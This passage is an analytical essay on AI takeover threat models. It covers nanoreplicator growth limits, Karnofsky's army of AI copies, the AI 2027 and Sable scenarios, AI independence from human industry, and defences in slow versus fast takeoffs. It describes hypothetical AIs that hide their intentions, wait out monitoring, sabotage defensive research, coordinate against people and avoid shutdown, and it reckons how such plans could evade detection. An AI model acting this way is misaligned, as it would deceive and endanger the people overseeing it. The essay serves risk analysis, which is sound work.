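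Delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose that machines produce their own weight in parts every day, but that each part takes ten days to become a working machine. If *a* is the daily output per unit of machinery and *L* is the delay, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* e<sup>−*gL*</sup>

With no delay, the stock would double every 17 hours. With the ten-day delay, it would double every four days, and making the machines ten times as productive would only cut this to two days. The same arithmetic applies to molecular machines, so they would need short delays as well as fast arms to multiply quickly.

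Smaller machines can multiply faster. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks, mainly because most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. Drexler relied on the same scaling, but the engineer applied it to machines that people already know how to build.

Binder's rates are maximums for an economy that puts growth first. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

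### From robots to nanotechnology

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar figure for robot factories, which are the second of three stages they describe. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this makes individual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, and that the manual workforce doubles as office workers switch jobs, so that physical output rises about tenfold in total. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and the robot population at first doubles about once a year. In the third stage, nanotechnology shortens the doubling time to days or weeks.

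The last figure comes from animals. Davidson and Hadshar excluded bacteria as too simple to rebuild an economy and looked for fast-breeding animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks.

They call their work a "rough research note", and the roughness shows in their other estimate of the final speed. They assumed that robots become cheaper as production grows, and extended the trend until robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth. Depending on how fast costs fall, the doubling time ends up at a few days, a few hours or less than a second. That range is too wide to be very informative, so the animals are the main evidence.

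Some LessWrong readers objected to the animal comparison in *The Industrial Explosion*. One argued that evolution never selected for the fastest possible replicator, so fruit flies limit a superintelligence's designs no more than cheetahs limit the speed of a vehicle. Another asked why a superintelligence would bother with large robots if it could go straight to nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar agree that growth could be faster if AI developed nanotechnology early.

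A third reader thought that even a year might be too fast, because a solar-powered factory has to wait for its panels to collect enough energy to make new panels. Someone replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, also lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two.

### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a device is the time it takes to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the energy went into making new panels and nothing else limited production, their number could grow by at most 10 per cent a day. With continuous reinvestment, the shortest possible doubling time is about 0.69 times the payback time, so an economy that runs on these panels could not keep doubling more often than about every seven days.

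Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designed one to last a single year. It is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two very thin layers of light-absorbing material inside. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night. At that rate, it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

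Besides panels, an economy needs cables and voltage converters, which raise the payback time to 1.7 days. Batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise it to about ten days. Binder then counted the energy in the factories that make all this equipment and the time materials spend being smelted, assembled and moved. Across his designs, the shortest doubling time ranged from about ten days to a month.

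These limits apply only to energy production, and robots or computer chips could multiply more slowly. The design also exists only on paper. It depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. In *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this kind of engineering study, Binder's.

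Storing and transmitting power would also slow the growth of a nanotechnological economy. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, however precisely a machine places its atoms, and long power lines still need a lot of metal. Binder therefore expects such an economy to take weeks to double if it stores power overnight and sends it across a country. He could not rule out a doubling time of several days if it did everything locally.

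Some algae and photosynthetic bacteria already double every couple of hours in good conditions. Binder sets them aside because they can't generate electricity, form large, stable structures or send energy over long distances, so they could never support an industry. That is a good reason to ignore them when forecasting economic growth, but it is much less reassuring about weapons, because a machine built to kill people doesn't need to be capable of industrial production.

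### Replicators that eat the living world

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial replicators might reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an idea later called "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate whether they could. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and "biovorous" machines use living matter for materials and fuel.

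Freitas estimated that the simplest such machine would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed them down, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours, but he spends most of his paper explaining why they probably couldn't.

Tiny machines move through the air at roughly the speed of the wind, so they would need about a month to spread around the world from a single starting point. Starting in many places at once would remove most of this delay. Waiting to collect enough sulphur could also make copying up to 41 times slower, because Drexler's designs contain much more of it than living things do. A designer might choose other elements, however.

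Waste heat is a much harder limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules. The Earth radiates heat into space faster only when it is hotter. The machines consume half of the biosphere in their last doubling, so they can finish that doubling quickly only by heating the whole planet.

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
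| 4 °C | 20 months |
| 19 °C | 4 months |
| 92 °C, to the boiling point of water | 2 weeks |
| 219 °C, hot enough to set wood alight | 4 days |

More efficient machines would release less heat and could finish sooner. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, every duration in the table would be a thousand times shorter, but Freitas knew of no design nearly that efficient. Even after billions of years of evolution, plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

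He concluded that people could detect fast grey goo by its heat, and that slow grey goo would give them time to respond. Plants might even grow back as fast as the goo consumed them if it stayed below a yearly limit, somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter.

This is a strong argument that machines could not destroy the biosphere within hours, but it has little bearing on the scenario in "AGI Ruin", which needs far less material. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, making a tonne of machines releases about as much heat as burning 3,000 litres of petrol. In Freitas's example, with 100-second copying and a limit of 19 °C of warming, the machines could multiply at full speed until they weighed 50 million tonnes, when they would reach the planetary heat limit.

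Even a small stock of machines would need a power supply, and the faster it multiplied, the more power it would need. Half of the tonne would be built in the last doubling, so at Freitas's energy figure the demand would be as follows.

| Doubling time | From one picogram to one tonne | Average power during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 500 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 2.5 days | 14 megawatts |
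| 1 day | 2 months | 0.6 megawatts |
| 1 week | 14 months | 83 kilowatts |

An AI could run the weekly version in a warehouse without attracting much attention. The 100-second version would need half the output of a large nuclear reactor and half a tonne of suitable raw material, all delivered to one place in less than two minutes. Faster growth is therefore harder to hide even at this small scale, at least for machines that grow in one place.

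### Machines that live on air and sunlight

Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would not need a power supply because they would spread through the atmosphere. Freitas considered something very similar called "gray dust", consisting of floating, solar-powered machines built almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

The time needed to collect the energy for a copy limits these machines too, but they are much thinner than any solar panel. A sphere with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre contains less than 3 grams of material per square metre facing the sun, compared with 100 grams for Binder's film. Freitas estimated that a machine of this size would need 3 to 15 hours of daylight to collect enough energy for one copy. Collecting enough carbon from the air would take more than 3 hours.

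Smaller machines could copy themselves faster, but ultraviolet light would break their bonds, so they would need a shield. Allowing for the shield, Freitas put the smallest practical radius at about 275 nanometres and the copying time at about 46 minutes. The descendants of a single machine would then block 1 per cent of the world's sunlight in less than two days. That calculation assumes constant strong daylight. At 200 watts per square metre, the day-and-night average Binder uses for a sunny site, blocking that much sunlight would take about five days.

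If such machines are possible at all, physics seems to allow them to multiply in days. But Freitas's figures leave out much that would slow them down, including failed copies, cloud, rain and the difficulty of fitting a complete factory into a machine the size of a dust speck. The figures are best read as an upper limit on speed that a real machine would probably not reach.

They would also be hard to notice in time. Freitas thought the instruments of 2000 could detect a 1 per cent loss of sunlight, but by then the dust would weigh nearly 4 million tonnes. In his faster calculation, it would have passed one tonne about half a day earlier. Monitors that count particles in the air might detect a few tonnes, but only if somebody built versions that could distinguish the machines from ordinary dust. For replicators on the seabed, he estimated that existing instruments would detect the extra warmth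 at around 20,000 tonnes. He was right that all these disasters would be detectable before they consumed the biosphere, but an attack on people could come much sooner.

### A strike within hours of the first machine

To produce a tonne of machines within six hours of the first one, the machines would have to double in number every six minutes. That is more than twice as fast as the fastest bacteria in ideal conditions, and they would have to sustain it for 60 generations with no shortage of food or power. They would then have to reach people everywhere. The wind takes weeks to carry them around the world from one starting point. An AI could send samples to many cities first, but parcels take days. A worldwide strike within hours of the first machine is therefore very unlikely, even if the AI has already solved every problem of design and manufacture.

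Weeks or months are easier to defend. If the AI needs twelve weeks to develop a machine that can copy itself, and the machines then double once a day, the tonne is ready about five months after the AI becomes superintelligent. If they double every hour instead, copying adds only a few days, so development and delivery take up nearly all the time.

The strike itself could still be sudden. Freitas describes an attacker whose machines multiply as quietly as possible, then stop multiplying and attack all at once. Yudkowsky's 2022 version has essentially the same plan.

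Slower replication gives defenders more time to notice. Freitas thought defenders would have the advantage while the attacker's machines were still multiplying, because they could prepare in advance and because destroying a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. But he assumed the defenders would have equally advanced technology. His method for cleaning gray dust out of the air uses about 88,000 tonnes of defensive nanorobots. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle accept that effective countermeasures would take significant effort to develop and deploy. If a misaligned AI built the first replicators, nobody else would have these defences. People would have to discover the project before the machines were ready, using ordinary evidence such as its orders, laboratory work or electricity use.

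## Does the danger depend on nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky treats nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He argues that if self-copying molecular machines turned out to be impossible, or took decades to develop, a superintelligence would find another route to overwhelming power.

This defence reverses the arithmetic of the five links, all of which had to hold, because people are safe from five separate routes only if every route fails. If each route had a 30 per cent chance of success and the routes were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 83 per cent. Ruling one out would lower that only to 76 per cent.

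However, almost any route to catastrophe requires an AI to avoid detection for a while, secure plenty of computing power and get people or machines to act for it. If any of these is harder than Yudkowsky expects, all the routes that depend on it become less likely.

A lower bound also has to be achievable, so if molecular machines are in doubt, a cautious version of the argument should start from abilities that nobody doubts. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* assumes no nanotechnology beyond existing biology, no manipulation beyond that of a skilled con artist, and no recursive self-improvement, and still concludes that AI could be dangerous. According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an AI strategist with enough drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons could overthrow humanity without any "magical" technology.

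Another limit of this defence is that it supports the claim that an AI could overpower humanity but doesn't show how quickly. In "AGI Ruin", everyone can die within the same second because of what the nanomachines can do. Anyone who drops the nanomachines from the argument has to work out the timing again for the other ways an AI could overpower humanity.

### An army of ordinary minds

The argument made by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doesn't require superintelligence either. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he considers a scenario in which AI systems are no more capable than skilled people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would work together against humanity, and leaves the reasons to other essays.

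Karnofsky's argument rests on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money, rent more chips and find cheaper ways to run themselves.

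People could still switch off the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to need a safe "headquarters", which human allies might own on their behalf. Until it was ready, he expects most of them to behave well while they waited for a chance to revolt. He argues that limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger, because one escaped AI could copy itself onto any chips it managed to rent.

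One objection is that rival companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that the important balance of power is between all the AIs and all the people. This reply depends on his earlier assumption that the AIs take the same side. If some of them preferred to make deals with humans, the 300 million AIs would not all be united against people.

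Karnofsky shows that an AI takeover doesn't require exotic technology or genius. But he gives no timetable, and in his main version AIs become numerous mostly because companies profit from making more of them. A world with hundreds of millions of AI workers would look very different from the fairly ordinary one in which Yudkowsky's AI orders its proteins.

### Two stories of takeover

Yudkowsky has since told a slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's central claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The middle of the book illustrates this with a fictional company, Galvanic, whose AI, Sable, starts a pandemic of engineered cancers. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*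 notes that AI researchers are the first targets.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a tenth of the world's population is dead six months after the outbreak in the book's scenario. Sable-mini, a smaller version of the AI, can propose a cure for an individual patient in an hour, so people devote every graphics chip in the world to running it. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later the cancers return, and factories start producing humanoid robots.

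At this stage Sable needs most people alive. The survivors hand over the world's chips and build the machines that will replace them. Nothing up to this point requires molecular manufacturing.

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander describe an AI takeover achieved mostly through politics. It happens in one of the scenario's two endings, where the AI's developers keep racing. A leading American company finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. China is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it.

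By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to much of the US government. It could perhaps stage a coup immediately, but people might still unplug it, so it continues to give excellent advice. In 2028, the United States and China set up special zones where AI directs the building of robot factories, at first by instructing human workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

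In *AI 2027*, the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 60 times human speed. Together they can do about as much thinking as 18 million people, a small fraction of Karnofsky's army, so the AI relies much more on being trusted than on numbers. *AI 2027* adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

### Who would keep the power on?

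Both fictional AIs put off killing everyone because their computers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, all of which people provide. The research group AI Impacts calls killing everyone before securing a supply chain "potential murder-suicide", since the AI could destroy itself too.

Yudkowsky presents his diamondoid bacteria as a weapon, but they would also avoid this problem. Machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight could presumably help build power supplies and computers as well. An AI could find other weapons, but would have much more trouble finding another way to replace human industry so quickly.

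*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people could see an ordinary robot industry being built and attack it before it was finished. Until then, the AI would depend on an electricity grid and a few data centres, which would be vulnerable to sabotage or air strikes.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and repair one another. She argues that AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us".

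In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra debates the milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. He points out that robots spread slowly even once they work. They may also do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person for the rest, so people would have to be at every mine and telephone pole. Much of the knowledge that keeps chip factories running isn't written down, so he thinks it might take decades to restart them if their staff vanished. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

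Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She thinks the danger changes once the number falls to thousands, because an AI might then need only a small group of people it had bribed or coerced. The number would have to halve every nine months to fall from 30 million to 3,000 in ten years. Cotra would like someone to start measuring it, which nobody has done yet.

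As long as an AI without rapid molecular manufacturing needs many people to keep it running, it has reason to wait, bargain with them, or help them automate the economy.

### How much would an AI need?

Byrnes thinks the danger depends less on nanotechnology than it seems to. In an online exchange with a critic, he set exotic nanotechnology aside and imagined that everyone on Earth had suddenly died. In this scenario, one AI as clever as John von Neumann is still running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots.

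The robots scavenge chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and they assemble more robots from spare parts to speed up the search. Solar panels last about thirty years and chips can last for decades, so the AI has plenty of time to learn to make new ones. Byrnes adds that the AI's chip industry could be much simpler than ours. It could use electron-beam lithography, which is too slow to compete commercially, and make up for the slowness with enormous numbers of machines.

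His critic objected that the power grid would collapse within days. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for that reason. The critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild, "albeit painfully and slowly", but still thought the first dangerous AIs would need far more computing power than Byrnes expected.

Their disagreement is largely about the size of the AI. A high-end chip draws about 700 watts. If solar panels average 40 watts per square metre over day and night, the chip needs 18 square metres of them, which would fit on the roof of a house. A one-gigawatt data centre needs 25 square kilometres of panels, along with cooling and a lot of maintenance. Byrnes's survivor is plausible if it is the compact, brain-like AI he expects somebody to invent, but an AI like those of 2026, which run in large data centres, would find it much harder to survive.

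Byrnes does show that an AI might risk doing without people before it reached Cotra's milestone. That milestone requires an AI population that could grow indefinitely from the day people disappear. An AI that could survive on existing equipment for twenty years would only need to be confident that it could learn whatever else it needed in that time.

### Control without killing

An AI could also take control of human workers instead of replacing them. Cotra accepts that AIs might hold power over the world while people still did essential physical work. Byrnes gives the example of Stalin, who became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence. Byrnes's critic replied that Stalin took years, started from a powerful post in an existing party, and never had to build a civilisation from nothing. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover, but it does little to rule out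 a slow one. An AI that already advised governments would, like Stalin, start from a strong position.

Lifland doubts that the AI would need to kill people even at the end of the scenario. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, recorded after the scenario came out, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. People could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

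Finally, an AI might attack before it was ready, because it did not value its own survival or misjudged how much it needed people. Waiting is risky even for a careful AI, since its makers could discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. Suppose it needs two years to build an independent industry. If the risk of discovery is 1 per cent a month, it has a 79 per cent chance of staying undiscovered. At 5 per cent a month, the chance is only 29 per cent. An AI that thought it had a 50 per cent chance of surviving on scavenged equipment if it attacked immediately would wait in the first case and attack in the second. Closer monitoring could therefore provoke an earlier attempt, though probably one with less chance of success.

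### The same danger on a different schedule

Ruling out nanotechnology might lower the probability of a takeover only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with molecular machines and, if that fails, a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by another route. Its total chance is 60 per cent, and it would still be 50 per cent without molecular machines. Someone who finds Lee's obstacles convincing would give the other routes a much lower chance over the next decade, so nanotechnology would account for a larger share of the danger.

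The course of events would change much more.

| Route | Time needed | What people might see | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines (Yudkowsky, 2022) | About five months on generous assumptions | Unusual orders, laboratory work and electricity use | The machines do not work, or multiply too slowly |
| Many human-level AIs (Karnofsky) | Not stated | AI throughout the economy, and occasional misbehaviour | The AIs do not cooperate, or people shut them down early |
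| Engineered pandemic (Yudkowsky and Soares) | More than a year from the outbreak | A pandemic, followed by mass automation | People discover the cause, or refuse to rely on the AI |
| Political influence and robots (*AI 2027*) | About two and a half years from the last good chance to stop it | Warning signs at the company, then robot factories | One committee member votes the other way, or governments slow down |

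The molecular route could fail because of chemistry, whatever people did. The other routes use technology closer to what already exists, and most of the ways they could fail involve human decisions. They are also easier to notice, but people may not be alarmed by what they see. In *AI 2027*, investors put trillions of dollars into the robot zones, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without incident.

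A takeover that lasts three years gives people three years to respond only if they can still take back control during that time. Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the AI kills anyone. He told AXRP that the AI waits mainly because it loses little by waiting and wants to be extremely sure of its industrial base, though he said his group had not thought very hard about the exact timing.

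Some reviewers of the 2025 book accept the danger without accepting such a sudden rise in ability. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a short review listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, considers the risk of AI takeover enormously important but criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming, without saying so, that AI progress would make a sudden jump. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, contrasts the certainty of Yudkowsky's institute with the uncertainty of most people in AI safety, including himself. The scenario he helped to write has a series of weaker AIs before the dangerous one. Mowshowitz is closer to the book's view. In *Book Review*, he would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

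MacAskill's objection concerns what happened before the outbreak. If AI progress is smooth, Galvanic or one of its competitors would probably have built a slightly weaker version of Sable first, and that AI might have tried something similar and failed. The objection does not depend on how long Sable's takeover lasts, which in the book is more than a year.

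## Is a gradual takeoff easier to defend against?

A gradual takeoff may be safer mainly because people could learn from the weaker versions that MacAskill expects to come before an AI like Sable. By the time an AI could overpower humanity, people would also have powerful AI of their own, and no single project would be far ahead of the others. Each of these advantages depends on conditions that a slow takeoff does not guarantee.

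### Weaker systems fail first

If AI systems eventually learn to deceive the people who train them, the first to try in a gradual takeoff would probably do it badly. Researchers could catch one, work out how the deception arose, change the training and check whether the next, slightly stronger system still did it. In a fast takeoff, the first deception they faced might already be skilful. A longer takeoff also leaves more time for safety research, which matters even if AIs do most of that research, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out.

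A gradual takeoff also makes warning shots more likely. A harmful but survivable incident might persuade governments where arguments have failed. Suppose an AI's chance of succeeding in a takeover rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent, and some AI makes an attempt every six months on average. The first attempt would fail about seven times in eight if the rise took four years, but less than one time in ten if it took a month.

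This calculation assumes the AIs are reckless. An AI that judged its chances well would wait until they were good, so warning shots have to come from AIs that misjudge their chances or have some reason to hurry. For a warning shot to help, people must also draw the right lesson from it and act on that lesson.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, thinks AI could strengthen defence as well as attack. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts the AI 2027 scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous destructive power by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

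He wants most defences to "armor the sheep", meaning to make people harder to hurt, and to rely less on hunting down attackers. Against pandemics he proposes cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He roughly guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer and stop the outbreak from growing.

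The multiplication assumes the measures reach everyone. If each covered only half of all encounters, the combined reduction would be about threefold, and measles would still spread easily. Most of the benefit therefore comes near the end of a very large building programme. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. He admits that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms made of mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either would give an AI such a sudden and complete victory.

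Even an incomplete defence could be useful. An AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, and Buterin argues that a high chance of partial failure would discourage it from attacking.

In software, he expects defenders to win in the end. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many bugs at first, but once developers have the same tool, they can remove bugs before releasing the code. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. He thinks a person helped by a slightly weaker AI could hold out against a stronger persuader. Politicians, officials and programmers need this help most urgently, because in *AI 2027* a few of their decisions determine the outcome.

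Buterin names three conditions for defence to succeed. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, be able to hack all their defences at once, or dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would build defences in time. In the replies to Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he asked why nobody had prepared for the delusions that chatbots can encourage by building an AI beforehand to talk people out of them. He added that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest massively in early defences. Covid is only one case, but it is a close one, because it killed millions of people and should have prompted largely the same defences that Buterin proposes.

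### How large a lead is safe?

Buterin's defences work only if the defenders' AI roughly keeps pace with the attacker's. He told 80,000 Hours that this depends on how AI capabilities grow. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader's capabilities and a follower's stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. In the worst case, somebody makes a sudden leap, perhaps by discovering nanotechnology, and uses it to find all the other improvements first.

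A simple model shows how a small lead could become a large one. Suppose that an AI's power doubles whenever the time left before some final explosion halves. If a rival follows the same curve *L* months behind, and the leader has *t* months left, the leader is stronger by a factor of

1 + *L* / *t*

If a rival is three months behind, the leader is 1.25 times as strong as the rival a year before the end, four times as strong a month before, and about 14 times as strong a week before. The ratio grows this much even though both projects progress without jumps and the rival never falls more than three months behind.

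Kokotajlo fears that a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take more than three months. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

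Whether a defender six months behind can respond in time depends on how long the attack takes to prepare. An attack that requires three years of factory-building would leave the defender two and a half years after gaining the same ability. But if the attack requires only five months of secret laboratory work, as the molecular route might, the defender gains that ability a month after the strike.

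The defenders' AI also has to be on their side. Kokotajlo points out that in the ending of *AI 2027* where everyone dies, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, adds that the AIs developing the defences would then be allies of the attacker. They could do poor work on anything that would hinder it.

Davidson suggested a check for this kind of sabotage. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any excellent idea that the AI missed as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo thought that an AI could fund many impressive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop it, and that people would not agree that the omission was suspicious.

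A gradual takeoff also creates competition, which is a problem even for a project that makes its AI safe. In a fast takeoff, an AI far ahead of all others would face only humans. If it happened to be safe, it could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. In a gradual takeoff, a safe AI would face rival AIs nearly as strong, some of which might be misaligned and less restrained in how they compete.

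Suppose that six projects each have a 90 per cent chance of building a safe AI, and that their results are independent. If a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, all six must be safe, which has a 53 per cent chance. If a single safe AI is enough to protect everyone, the chance of failure is one in a million. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Buterin is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. But projects that use similar methods and data would probably succeed or fail together, and the more alike they are, the closer the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes to 90 per cent in both cases.

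Several misaligned AIs might also take the same side, as Karnofsky assumes. Lukas Finnveden, who also replied to Kokotajlo's post, argued that they would probably join forces and divide the gains. One commenter replied that an AI might prefer a deal with humans for 80 per cent of the world's future resources over a three-way split with other AIs. Another thought such a deal worthless because humans couldn't enforce it. Finnveden agreed that an alliance of AIs was not certain, but doubted that humans would credibly offer so much.

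### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's central objection applies however slowly AI improves. He argues that at some point an AI will become able to kill everyone, and that people have to make it safe on what he calls the "first critical try", because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares it to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. France had eleven years to prepare and the First World War to learn from. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where French commanders had expected the terrain to delay it for at least three days and probably a week. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France could not learn from the first battalion and rebuild the line before the next one arrived.

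A plan for correcting mistakes can fail too. In 1982, engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the lander's antenna, so they could never send another update. Yudkowsky counts a scheme in which several superintelligent AIs restrain one another as part of the same single try, because if it fails, nobody can try another.

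He also doubts that tests on weaker AIs can settle whether a stronger one is safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, and a weak AI may behave well because it knows it could not win.

In his 2024 essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes four ways AIs could have a decisive strategic advantage. A critical try arises whenever they have one.

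| Who could take over | Could people avoid this situation? |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it |
| Several AIs that coordinate | This is harder, because people would probably rely on some AIs to restrain others |
| Many AIs that each seize power within a short period, without coordinating | This is harder still, because cutting off communication between them does not help |
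| Many AIs that each seize power over a long period, without coordinating | This is easier than the short version, because people have time to correct each case |

A gradual takeoff helps most with the first and last of these, but it may make the second more likely, because it gives companies and armies time to come to depend on large numbers of AIs.

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. One safety researcher who replied to Yudkowsky's essay argued that each new level of AI ability carries some risk of catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can reduce that risk substantially. If a takeoff consists of 50 steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is about 40 per cent. Halving the risk of every step reduces the total to 22 per cent. Dividing a takeoff into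 small steps therefore gives people repeated chances to prepare, but it does not make the takeoff safe, and it may make people careless because no single step looks alarming.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker AIs, but denies that they can learn enough. Nobody has measured how well such lessons carry over to an AI that could overpower humanity. The only direct test would be to build one, and that would already be the critical try, when a failure could not be corrected.

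### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control in a gradual takeoff without any AI attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people. Businesses provide what ordinary people want because those people earn money to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. States have reason to represent their citizens because citizens' work pays for the state.

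If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, this dependence would disappear. Employers could replace striking workers, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Any company that insisted on human decisions would lose to competitors that did not. The winners could then spend their wealth influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

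Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but gradually lose their say in how the economy develops, and a harsher one, in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. This could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and every AI does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues propose some partial remedies but stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

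This danger may never produce a clear warning shot. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a risk with no single cause and no single defining event. Much of the defence would therefore have to involve managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such forecasts leave out resistance. In these forecasts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most powerful AI exists. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because he also expects major social conflict, and a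 divided society could find it harder to agree on any defence.

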